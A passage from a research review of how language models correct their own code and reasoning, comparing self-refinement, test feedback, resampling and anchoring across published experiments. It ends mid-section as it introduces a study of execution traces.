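Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a benchmark called CorrectBench. Self-Refine improved accuracy, averaged over several models, on all six reasoning datasets they tried it on. The gains ranged from 1.1 points on commonsense questions to 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They did not run Self-Refine on code.

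Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. The baseline prompt asked for little more than a final answer in a fixed format. The Self-Refine prompt began with nine worked examples and had the model write its solution as a Python program, so the comparison also measures the effect of a better first prompt. The baseline scored only 18.6% on GPQA. The usual version of that test has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%, and something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the baseline score.

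The feedback prompt also contains the sentence "There is an error in the code above", whether or not there is one. This sentence is usually true and encourages useful changes when most first answers are wrong, but it encourages the model to break correct answers when most are right. Huang and colleagues instead used prompts that left open whether the answer was right, and their models often started from high accuracy.

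CorrectBench contains better evidence for another method, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe). The model answers a question, writes questions that would check the facts in its answer, answers those independently, and then revises its original answer. Tie and colleagues tested CoVe on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had already sorted into right and wrong. It corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. By the formula above, a review with those rates raises accuracy whenever the initial accuracy is below about 84%.

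On HumanEval, CoVe raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 77.0%, while RCI, which just asks the model to find problems with its previous answer, lowered it to 67.5%. More text doesn't seem to explain CoVe's advantage. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning used about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) per problem and scored 69.5%, while CoVe used about 2,000 and scored 75.0%. The samples are small, at roughly 100 to 150 questions per dataset, but the result is plausible because a verification question such as "Is 1900 a leap year?" can bring out knowledge that a request to look for problems does not.

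Even in CorrectBench, gains without external tools were far from universal. A tool-free version of Reflexion, another early method, lost 18.8 points on school mathematics. DeepSeek-V3, which already had a high baseline, improved little or not at all under most methods.

### Tests written by the same model

If nobody has supplied tests, the model can write and run its own, but the expected outputs still come from the model. Suppose a model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a one-line function on that premise, then a test in which 1900 should return true. The function passes because the test contains the same error. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of model-written tests, which tend to reflect the incorrect code they were written alongside.

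Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how well such tests work. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for every problem, and then had two rounds to revise any program that failed. The next table shows results for two of the models on HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many scoring tests as HumanEval.

| Feedback | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
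|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 89.0% | 87.8% |
| Benchmark's tests, with details of the failure | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Own tests, verdict only | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Own tests, with details of the failure | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| Trace of a run on own inputs, no expected output | 87.2% | 88.4% |

Details of a failed test helped the model when the tests were correct, but did harm when the model had written the tests itself. On the simpler benchmarks, 77% to 90% of the self-written tests had correct expected outputs. But one wrong test is enough to fail a correct program, and all ten tests were correct for only 44% to 59% of problems. On HumanEval, 46% of Claude's programs failed its own tests, and about four in five of those programs were correct. The model often changed the correct program instead of recognising that the test was wrong.

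Showing the models only a trace, without the expected outputs, avoided most of this damage. GPT-4o improved slightly and Claude got slightly worse. Neither came close to the result with correct tests, which fits the earlier argument that a trace cannot provide a missing rule.

A false premise shared by a program and its tests would produce the opposite error, a wrong program that passes all the tests the model wrote for it. Chen and colleagues also recorded these cases, and regrouping their figures gives the share of wrong programs that passed.

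| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 22% | 20% |
| MBPP | 33% | 33% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2% | 4% |

Not all of these passes come from a shared premise, because a test suite may omit the input that matters. Still, the differences between benchmarks suggest that shared premises play a part. MBPP often describes a task in a single sentence, so the model has to assume a lot. Competition problems like those in LiveCodeBench usually spell out their rules, so errors are more likely to come from a faulty algorithm than from a false assumption about the task. Self-written tests can expose a faulty algorithm if the model can work out small examples correctly. On LiveCodeBench, most of the GPT-4o programs that failed their own tests were wrong. Verdicts from self-written tests raised GPT-4o's accuracy there from 46.0% to 49.1% but did not improve Claude's.

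Experiments in this setting can still use hidden labels. As Chen and colleagues point out, Reflexion gives the model feedback from tests the model wrote, but uses the benchmark's hidden tests to decide whether a program needs repair. This protects correct programs from revision, just as answer labels protected correct answers in the reasoning experiments.

### Training models to correct themselves

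All of these methods rely on prompts, but developers can also train a model to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an influential early example. The model makes two attempts at each training problem with no feedback in between, and earns extra reward when the second improves on the first. On competition mathematics, the original Gemini model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first, but after training it scored 4.4 points higher. The training used correct answers, but the model didn't need them afterwards.

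In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a specially trained model simulates running its program and revises the program based on the simulation. Its pass rate rose from 57.8% for first programs to 63.2% for final ones. Two open models without that training gained nothing from this loop and tended to get slightly worse. Simulation can reveal that a program doesn't do what the model intended, but it can't reveal that the intention was wrong.

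Training can also change how readily a model reconsiders. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematics problems even though over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts. That habit helps when the model already has the right premise but has failed to use it.

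### When the critic shares the belief

None of these experiments separates structural faults from premise faults, so their implications for false premises are partly inferred. The distinction matters because it affects how much a second attempt helps. Two models might each get 10% of their first answers wrong, one because it makes random slips, with a 10% chance of error on every question, and the other because it holds false beliefs that always make it fail the same tenth of the questions. A fresh attempt would correct 90% of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

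Besides attempting the problem again, a reviewer can compare the parts of a program with each other, which helps with structural faults. In the leap-year function with the stray "and", a careful reviewer can notice that the code contradicts its opening comment. The one-line function has no such contradiction, so a reviewer who believes the same rule as its author has no reason to object.

A failing test normally shows the model that there is a problem, which is the first of the four steps to a corrected premise. Without one, the model's own review has to do this too. If a model is certain that every fourth year is a leap year, its chance of noticing a problem is close to zero, and so is its chance of completing all four steps. More rounds won't help much, because each new review starts from the same belief.

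A model's beliefs are not always that firm, and it may state the century rule when asked but fail to apply it while writing code. Tsui's lower bound suggests that models have the knowledge to catch at least 4% to 11% of the errors they leave uncorrected, and the results for CoVe suggest that separate factual questions are a good way to find these errors. For programs, this means asking the model about the premise, such as which century years are leap years, without showing it the code, and then comparing the answer with what the code assumes.

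The same procedure is risky when the model has never encountered the right premise, as with a function in a company's private code. Its answer to the separate question will probably repeat the guess it made in the program, and the agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. The program would still fail a test written by someone who knows how the function behaves, because that test doesn't depend on the model's guess.

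## Experiments with failing tests: which errors get repaired

Repair loops with externally written tests fix many programs, but fix some errors far more often than others. Most experiments sort failures by how the program failed, such as by crashing or returning a wrong answer. Readers usually have to infer why it failed, and therefore whether the fault was structural or a wrong premise.

### Self-Debug and its kinds of feedback

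In 2023, a common way to get better code from a language model was to sample many programs and pick the best. Self-Debug, which Chen and colleagues introduced that year, instead has the model revise its failed program. They compared four kinds of feedback. The simplest was a verdict on whether the program was correct, and unit-test feedback added the error message or the wrong output. The model generated the other two itself. It either explained its code line by line, as in rubber-duck debugging, or wrote a trace by simulating a run, so the trace contained no outside information.

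The table gives GPT-4's accuracy at translating C++ programs into Python and at writing short Python functions from a description (MBPP). GPT-4 is now far out of date.

| Feedback | Translation | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 77.3% | 72.8% |
| Model's own verdict, no tests run | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| Verdict from tests | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| Test results | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| Test results and explanation | 90.4% | 80.4% |
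| Test results and simulated trace | 89.5% | 80.2% |

The prompts already contained the tests used for this feedback, but GPT-4 evidently couldn't simulate its programs well enough to predict the failures. Its score rose 0.9 points when it judged its own translations and 11.5 points when it saw the test results. Explanations and simulated traces added little once the model had the test results.

Wrong outputs accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's successful repairs in translation and 69% of GPT-4's on MBPP, and crashes accounted for the rest. These figures don't show that wrong outputs are easier to repair, because they count only the successes. In these cases, the first program was usually very close to a correct one. Over 30% of the successful repairs in translation dealt with differences between the two languages. For example, dividing the whole number 7 by 2 gives 3 in C++ but 3.5 with Python's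 `/`. Code that carries the C++ rule over to Python rests on a false premise, but a model that knows both languages can probably correct it after seeing one wrong output.

### Crashes and wrong answers

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each problem and classified each failure by the type of exception that Python raised. The study counted both repaired and unrepaired failures, so repair rates can be compared across error types. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed 119 of the 229 programs that had failed at first. They repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses an undefined name, and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion failures.

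*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) found much the same order in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. McAndrews attributes the order to what the error messages contain. A traceback, the report Python prints after a crash, names the missing variable, while "expected 5, got 3" gives only a symptom.

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested four models on 32 LeetCode problems that the models had failed most often. The models had up to ten rounds, and after a wrong answer they saw the input, the expected output and the actual output.

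| Type of failure | Seven models, HumanEval | Small models, HumanEval | Small models, MBPP | Four models, LeetCode (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 77% | 50–67% | 25–55% | – |
| Invalid syntax | 66% | 100% (few cases) | 40% (few cases) | – |
| Wrong type | – | 33–67% | 22–67% | – |
| Any runtime error | – | – | – | 83% |
| Wrong answer | 45% | 4–24% | 7–35% | 34% |
| Too slow | – | – | – | 19% |

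Part of the gap on LeetCode may come from how Zhang and Kothari count repairs. An error counts as fixed if the next program passes more tests than the previous one. A program that crashes on its first test passes none, so almost any program that runs will count as a repair. A program with a wrong answer may already pass 98% of the tests, so the next program must pass even more to count as a repair. Even so, crashes were not always easy to fix. The models fixed 24 of 29 runtime errors in Python but only 4 of 17 in Java, and GPT-4.1-mini fixed none of its ten.

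The high repair rate for name errors is also weaker evidence than it seems that models can correct a wrong premise. Arimbur attributes these errors mostly to incomplete output. If a model leaves out part of its program, it can fix the error by writing the whole program, without correcting any mistaken idea.

Some models repair wrong answers more often than others. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, the two models that reason before answering fixed 52% to 60% of them, while the other two fixed 24% to 31%. Arimbur found that the prompt also matters. Two rounds of repair gained 12.2 points when the prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out what the error showed and what had caused it, compared with 6.7 when the prompt only asked for corrected code. Some of this difference could be noise, because the model's first-attempt accuracy varied by three points between runs with the same initial prompt.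 Still, both results suggest that a failed assertion often contains more information than a model uses.

On MBPP, Arimbur's models repaired about 63% of assertion failures, compared with 45% on HumanEval. Arimbur attributes the difference to MBPP's problems being shorter, which makes faulty logic easier to diagnose. Alternatively, a failed assertion may give the model information it had to guess from MBPP's brief descriptions, such as the format of the result.

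One of Zhang and Kothari's cases shows how failed tests can gradually correct a false assumption. The program had to find the lowest cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. OpenAI's o4-mini assumed that the best target was one of a few candidate values, so its program checked only those. The program returned 122 instead of 118 on one test. The model added more candidates, but the new version returned 144 instead of 90 on another test. The next version checked five candidates in every case and passed all the tests. The model inferred from the two counterexamples that it had considered too few candidates, although no message had mentioned them.

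### Programs that run but model the wrong problem

A program's premises are easier to see in optimisation modelling, because the language model writes out the code's assumptions about the task in a mathematical model before it writes the code. It starts from a description in words, such as a factory's costs, orders and capacity, and turns this into variables, an objective and constraints. It then translates these into code for a solver, which is software that finds the best plan.

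*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an error syntactic if the code crashes or the solver finds that no solution is possible, and semantic if the code returns a value but misrepresents the problem. On IndustryOR, a set of applied problems, three rounds of self-reflection corrected 66.7% of syntactic errors but only 21.4% of semantic ones. The comparison is uneven because a crash produces an error message, whereas code for the wrong problem produces a plausible number and no sign that it is wrong. Correcting the semantic errors was therefore closer to intrinsic self-correction than to repair after a failed test.

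Error messages worked well on code that would not run. In the main experiments, returning them up to three times got 64.1% of such code to run on IndustryOR, 74.7% on ComplexLP and 81.8% on ComplexOR. The code that ran could still have modelled the wrong problem.

For semantic errors, Zhou and colleagues built a separate method, also called SemOPT. They trained a small model to score how well solver code matches a problem description. Its training data paired correct code with code that ran but was wrong, some of which they made by dropping a constraint from a correct program or swapping "minimise" for "maximise". If the first program scores 0.6 or less, SemOPT searches for a better one at the levels of overall strategy, mathematical model and code. This lets it choose a different strategy instead of patching code that implements the wrong one.

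The next table gives accuracy with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, writing the programs.

| Method | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Self-reflection on solver feedback | 54.8% | 39.6% | 38.9% |
| Trained scorer choosing among complete programs | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| Three-level search with an ordinary model as judge | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
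| SemOPT (three-level search with trained scorer) | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

The search contributed more than the scorer. Replacing the scorer with an ordinary language model lowered scores by about five points on each benchmark, while using the scorer without the search gave far worse results. The ComplexOR figures are rough because it has only 18 problems, but the biggest gain was on ComplexLP, which is larger.

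On 79 hard problems, SemOPT also solved 67.1% with about 25 calls to the model, while 25 rounds of self-refinement solved 55.7% with 26 calls. Beam search, a simpler method, solved 63.3% with 30 calls, only three problems fewer than SemOPT.

In one case, the problem description implied but didn't state that unmet demand could carry over to the next period. The first program used the standard assumption that stock can't fall below zero, and it ran without errors. During the search, the scorer gave 0.56 to a version that allowed a backlog and 0.44 to one that didn't, and SemOPT chose the version with the backlog. The scorer produces only a number, so its feedback didn't identify the false premise. The search had to generate a version with the right premise before the scorer could favour it.

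Matching the expected answer doesn't guarantee a correct model either. One problem set the total investment at 200,000 yuan, but SemOPT's program treated that as an upper limit. The answer was still right because the best plan spent the full amount anyway. Such cases were rare in a separate check of 100 problems, where 49 of SemOPT's programs gave the right value and people judged 47 of the models correct.

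### Errors left alone and errors edited in vain

A repair can fail because the model doesn't change the faulty code, or because it changes the code and gets it wrong again. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) separated these outcomes in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*. A model translated descriptions into SysML v2, a language engineers use to specify the parts and behaviour of systems such as vehicles. A checker used in industry tested each translation and returned its error messages to the model until none remained.

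Four models each attempted 151 descriptions, giving 604 cases. The first translation passed in 51% of them, and 84% had passed after one repair. All 604 passed within seven repairs.

LaVoie and colleagues then compared the checker's messages from one round to the next. Of 1,502 errors, 1,262 had disappeared by the next round and 240 remained. In 155 of those 240 cases, the checker flagged exactly the same code again, so the model had apparently left it alone. In the other 85, the same error message now pointed to different code, which suggests the model had tried a correction and failed.

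These groups correspond roughly to different steps in correcting a premise. A model that leaves the flagged code alone has probably failed to connect the message with its cause. A model that edits the code and gets the same message has probably found the right place but not the right fix. Some attempts can be misclassified. If a name has no definition, the proper repair may be to add one elsewhere in the file, and a failed attempt to do so would count as leaving the error alone. If there are several copies of an error, a model that fixes one but misses another would appear to have made a failed edit.

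Passing the checker is weak evidence that a translation is faithful to its description, as LaVoie and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a wheel's outer diameter is the hub diameter plus twice `tire.height`, but the tire has only a `width`. The checker reports that no feature named `height` exists. Adding the missing height would be a sound repair. Replacing `height` with `width` would probably satisfy the checker too, since both are lengths, but it would make the diameter wrong. An error message about a missing name can therefore lead a model to remove the error by introducing a false premise.

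### Misread tasks

When a model misreads its task, the right premise may already be in the prompt. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model was asked for countries where English and French are official languages, but its first database query found countries where both are spoken. The model's explanation of the query left out official status, so comparing the explanation with the question exposed the omission. The model then added the missing condition without any test.

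Akli and colleagues built a method, DualFix, that revises the task statement instead of the failed program. A second model rewrites the statement using the error message, and the original model writes a new program from it. If that program also fails, the second model rewrites the original statement using a short list of general rules, such as putting mathematical symbols into plain English, that must not add any facts. In the comparison method, Self-Fix, the model revises its failed code using the error message.

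| Share of failures fixed | Self-Fix | Rewriting rules only | DualFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, LiveCodeBench | 4.6% | 11.9% | 20.1% |
| Codestral 22B, LiveCodeBench | 7.9% | 21.6% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 27.8% | 36.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, APPS | 2.2% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Codestral 22B, APPS | 5.9% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 20.4% | 27.8% | 30.6% |

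The rules alone beat Self-Fix in every row, even though they don't use the failed program or the error message. One task was to add up all the numbers that can be read from consecutive digits of a string. The original statement gave this goal only as a formula in typesetting code. Three rounds of revision based on the error failed, but Codestral's next program passed once the rewritten statement gave the goal in words.

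Akli and colleagues take such results as evidence that many failures begin with the wording of the specification. That is plausible, but rewording a prompt also makes the model write a different program, which may be correct by chance. The experiment didn't test neutral rewording to measure this effect. DualFix also allows up to two new programs, while Self-Fix allows one, although the rules alone allow only one and still do better than Self-Fix.

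Rewording can help only if the task statement contains the right premise in some form. For example, a function for splitting money was supposed to raise an error when there were zero people, but the task statement didn't include this requirement, so no rule of this kind could have supplied it. For the two smaller models, between 67% and 83% of the failures were not repaired by any method in the comparison.

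### Error type as a proxy for the kind of fault

Structural faults and premise faults can each cause either a crash or a wrong answer. Premise faults may therefore not be harder to repair, even if wrong answers are repaired less often than crashes.

| | Structural fault | Premise fault |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A misspelled variable name | A call to a function that the library doesn't contain |
| Wrong answer | "and" instead of "or" in the full leap-year rule | A stock model that rules out a backlog |

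The error categories in these experiments also mix coding mistakes with misunderstandings of the task. Arimbur says that type errors, which crash the program, often come from misunderstanding what kind of input or output the task requires. Zhou and colleagues count a program as syntactically wrong if the solver finds no possible solution, but the contradictory constraints that cause this can come from misunderstanding the problem.

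McAndrews describes two crashes that look like premise faults. Every combination of models in the experiment failed on the same seven HumanEval problems. Five ended in assertion failures and two in name errors. In those two, all the models used the same wrong name and repeated it in every run, even though the traceback identified it. A message that a name is undefined works much like feedback that names a wrong premise, because it contradicts the belief that the name exists but doesn't give the right one. Two problems and a few very small models are weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if none of the models knew the right name.

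Some error messages also show what would be correct. In one of LaVoie and colleagues' examples, a model had used `state` as an attribute name, which SysML doesn't allow. The checker rejected the word and listed what it would have accepted instead. The syntax error came from a wrong premise about the language, and the message came close to naming it. Crashes may therefore be easy to repair as much because of what their messages reveal as because of the kind of fault behind them.

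A little arithmetic shows how weak the proxy is. Let q be the share of assertion failures that come from premise faults, and let r_p and r_s be the repair rates for premise and structural faults. Arimbur's figure of 45% then means that

0.45 = q × r_p + (1 − q) × r_s

Without an estimate of q, the share of assertion failures that come from premise faults, we can infer almost nothing about the repair rate for premise faults from the overall rate of 45%. If q is 50%, the rate for premise faults could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. If q is 80%, it is between 31% and 56%.

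Estimating q requires failures labelled by cause. *TGPR* (Ozerova and Trofimova, 2025) lists misread problem statements and hallucinations separately from syntax and semantic errors, but it reports how common each type was before and after training a model to repair code, not how often a repair fixed each type. Zhou and colleagues come closer. Of the 40 errors that SemOPT still made on the three harder benchmarks, they traced 9 to the overall strategy, 28 to the mathematical model and 3 to the solver code. Some of the 28 could be slips, such as an inequality pointing the wrong way, but most of the 37 errors made before the coding stage probably reflect a false premise about the task. Because these errors survived the search, false premises may account for a smaller share of the errors in first attempts.

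## Experiments with control groups: the feedback or the extra attempt

Every repair is also another attempt, and a model that fails a task once may pass it the next time without any feedback. A repair rate alone therefore can't show that feedback helped. The fair comparison is with resampling, which discards the failed program and asks for a new one from the original task. Both methods need an equal budget, such as the same number of generated programs.

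Extra attempts can fix many failures without any feedback. If each fresh program has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A repair loop that fixed 67% of failures in five turns would then do no better than five fresh programs written without feedback. But experimenters have to measure this baseline, because they can't calculate it from the average success rate alone. Suppose the 20% is an average of a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, where, for instance, every program relies on a wrong premise. Five fresh programs would then fix only 46% of the failures.

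### Repair at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison early on. In their design, a model writes several first programs for a task. For each program that fails, it sees the error and writes an explanation together with a repaired program. With n first programs and r repairs of each, the total number of programs is

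k = n + n × r

They compared the chance that any of these programs passes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent programs passes.

The gains from repair were modest. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best with many first programs and few repairs, and the best combination beat writing only fresh programs by 8%. Ten first programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of first programs.

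Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right. Their main comparison slightly favours repair, because it counts programs but not the text of the explanations. When they counted all the generated text, the overall pattern was the same. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked through the programs one at a time, as it would in a chat.

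### Explanations from a stronger model or a person

The explanations might have been the weak point, so Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model write them. The next table gives the share of repaired programs that passed all the tests.

| Code written by | Explanations written by | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | Code Llama 13B | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama 13B | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
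| Code Llama 13B | GPT-4 | 39.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | – | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

The weaker model also beat resampling at every budget when it used a stronger model's explanations. However, the budget counted only programs, not the explanations, and the stronger model could have solved some of the tasks itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether the explanations located faults more accurately or passed on knowledge that the weaker model lacked.

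In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 15 graduate students and one engineer to explain why 40 GPT-4 programs, drawn from 20 APPS tasks, had failed. Two of them explained each failure. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each of their explanations, and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

| Difficulty | Repairs passing with GPT-4's explanations | Repairs passing with people's explanations |
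|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Extra attempts can't explain this difference, because every explanation was followed by the same number of attempted repairs. The results depended heavily on the individual explanation. For one program, all 25 repairs passed after one of GPT-4's explanations and none passed after the other. At least one repair passed for 24 of the 40 programs with GPT-4's explanations and for 30 with people's. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, most of them easy.

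The human explanations were more accurate. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The people had seen GPT-4's explanations before writing their own.

In one case, GPT-4 mistook a premise fault for a structural one. The task was to find the winner of an election, defined as the candidate with more votes than any other. The program instead required more than half of all votes, so it called for a runoff when the leading candidate had 4 votes out of 11. GPT-4 said the program should accept half or more instead of strictly more than half. That change would not have fixed the failing test, and it kept the false premise about what counts as winning.

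An explanation can also be right about the fault but wrong about the fix. In another task, two players had to split a pile of cards, and each had to take at least one. The program started from a value that was possible only if one player took all the cards. A participant pointed this out but suggested starting from negative infinity, which would have made the program return negative infinity every time. Because the program was computing a minimum, it should have started from positive infinity.

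Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was seldom just copying a solution. But 42 proposed a small change to the program and 23 proposed a large one, such as a different method. Because most explanations did more than name a fault, the experiment can't show how well GPT-4 would have repaired the programs if told only what was wrong.

### Taking the repair message apart

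A typical repair message contains the failed code, the test results and an instruction to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) tested these parts separately on three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

For each model, İşcan started from eight stored programs per task and kept only the tasks where none of the eight had passed the visible tests. The main sample contained 290 cases, each pairing one model with one task, and covered 202 distinct tasks. In every condition, the model wrote four new programs for each case. A case counted as solved if at least one of them passed both the visible tests and further tests that never appeared in any prompt.

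| Added to the original task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed code, instruction and test results | 26 |
| Instruction only | 23 |
| Test results only | 15 |
| Failed code, instruction and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed code and instruction | 8 |

The instruction told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a corrected, different one. The test results listed up to six failed tests with their inputs and expected outputs. None of the conditions included an explanation of which premise was wrong.

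Showing the failed code with only the instruction gave the worst result. Resampling solved 25 cases that this condition missed, while this condition solved only 7 that resampling missed. İşcan later tested the instruction without the code to check whether the wording caused the poor result. That condition solved 23 cases, close to the 26 for resampling, so the poor result seems to come from the code or from the longer prompt it requires.

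Adding test results to the failed code made up for the loss. With both, the model solved 21 cases that it missed with the failed code alone, but missed 3 that it had solved. To check whether any extra text would have helped, a placebo prompt replaced the test results with an equal number of bullet points of generic advice. Prompts averaged 1,476 characters with the placebo and 1,483 with the test results. The test results beat the placebo in 22 cases and lost in 7, which suggests that their content mattered.

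That effect may not be robust, however. In a separate sample of 60 cases, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the test results. In a later experiment on 69 cases, the test results led to just one more solved case than the placebo.

When given test results without the code, the models solved only 15 cases. Resampling solved 23 cases that this condition did not, while 12 were solved only with the test results. The difference could be chance (the two-sided p-value is about 0.09), but there is no sign that expected outputs alone helped these models. A small model may not be able to work out the right premise from an expected output.

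### The exact McNemar test

The difference between 25 and 7 is large enough to be convincing, and the exact McNemar test quantifies how convincing it is. The test compares two methods tried on the same cases, with success or failure as the outcome. It uses only the discordant cases, where one method succeeds and the other fails, because cases where both succeed or both fail don't show which method is better.

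Resampling and the failed code had 25 + 7 = 32 discordant cases. If the methods were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that resampling would win at least 25 of the 32 is

P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(32, k) / 2³², for k from 25 to 32

Here C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 32. The sum is 4,514,873 / 4,294,967,296, or about 0.00105. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002.

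The calculation treats the 32 cases as independent, but some tasks appear more than once because several models failed them. İşcan checked whether this mattered by repeatedly redrawing whole tasks from the sample. The advantage of resampling over the failed code was 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 10.0), so the conclusion still holds.

Resampling also tied with the combination of failed code and test results. Each solved 26 cases, but only 6 were the same, so each solved 20 that the other missed. The tie doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The McNemar test gives a p-value of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, and a true difference of 4 points would be substantial when each method solved only 9% of the cases.

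The small overlap also does not prove that the two methods suit different tasks. Together they solved 46 cases, but with eight new programs per case instead of four. Resampling eight programs would also have solved more cases than resampling four, and two separate runs of resampling would not have solved exactly the same cases.

Failed code may be worth keeping when it is nearly right. Giving the model its failed code with the test results solved 8 fewer cases than resampling in the 159 cases where the best stored program passed none of the visible tests, but 10 more in the 109 where it passed at least a third. İşcan found this pattern after seeing the data and then tested it on new programs for 69 of the more promising cases. The combination beat resampling by 6 cases, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07, but the placebo did almost as well, so little of the gain can be attributed to the test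 results.

### Anchoring on failed code

One explanation for the harm done by failed code is anchoring, in which a model stays close to the program it was shown instead of considering a different approach. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) measured anchoring by comparing each program with the one before it. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

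| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed code and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed code and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed code, test output and a written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model gained 12.2 points when it was given the test output, but it gained 18.3 points from resampling, which used about half as much generated text. Without a resampling condition, the 12.2-point gain would have appeared to come from the test output.

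When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Asking for a written diagnosis before the retry reduced the similarity, but it never beat resampling by a statistically significant margin. Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the harm, because adding solved examples from other tasks made no detectable difference to the models' first attempts.

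Anchoring did less harm to better models. A DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt lost 13.8 points when it saw the failed code and a notice instead of starting afresh, while the Qwen model that solved 71% lost only 1.9 points. Verma argues that a better model's failed program is a better starting point for edits. The trend is based on six model configurations, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so today's leading models may not lose as much from seeing their own failed code.

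Verma's results don't fully agree with İşcan's. Real test output had no detectable advantage over a bare notice of failure in Verma's experiment, while test results did better than generic advice in İşcan's main sample. The difference may arise because İşcan kept only tasks that a model had already failed eight times.

Feedback can also beat resampling when the prompt leaves out the failed program. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters write programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, the model saw a short instruction that software had picked to match the failure, such as to lift an object after grasping it, but not the failed program. It recovered from 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for resampling. Instructions written for a different failure worked just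 as well, so the gain seems to come from general advice about the task rather than a correct diagnosis.

When the prompt also included the failed program and asked for an edited version, the recovery rate fell to 21.4%. Anchoring could explain the drop, but Aphale and Singh also changed the wording of the request, so they can't tell which change caused it.

In one of the experiments, the feedback itself contained a false premise. The robot had to grasp a nut by its rim to fit it in place, but the standard instruction after a failed grasp was to grasp objects at the centre. With that instruction, the model recovered from 82.5% of failures, compared with 97.5% when it resampled without feedback.

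Anchoring is a particular problem when the fault is a false premise, because the failed program contains that premise. A model that stays close to `year % 4 == 0` may well add an exception for 1900 and keep the rest of the rule. Discarding the program removes its influence but doesn't correct any false premise the model has learned.

### Traces compared with resampling

Adnan and Kuhn tested whether a trace of the failed run helps more than another attempt alone. They ran four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on HumanEval, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench tasks use a wide range of library functions.

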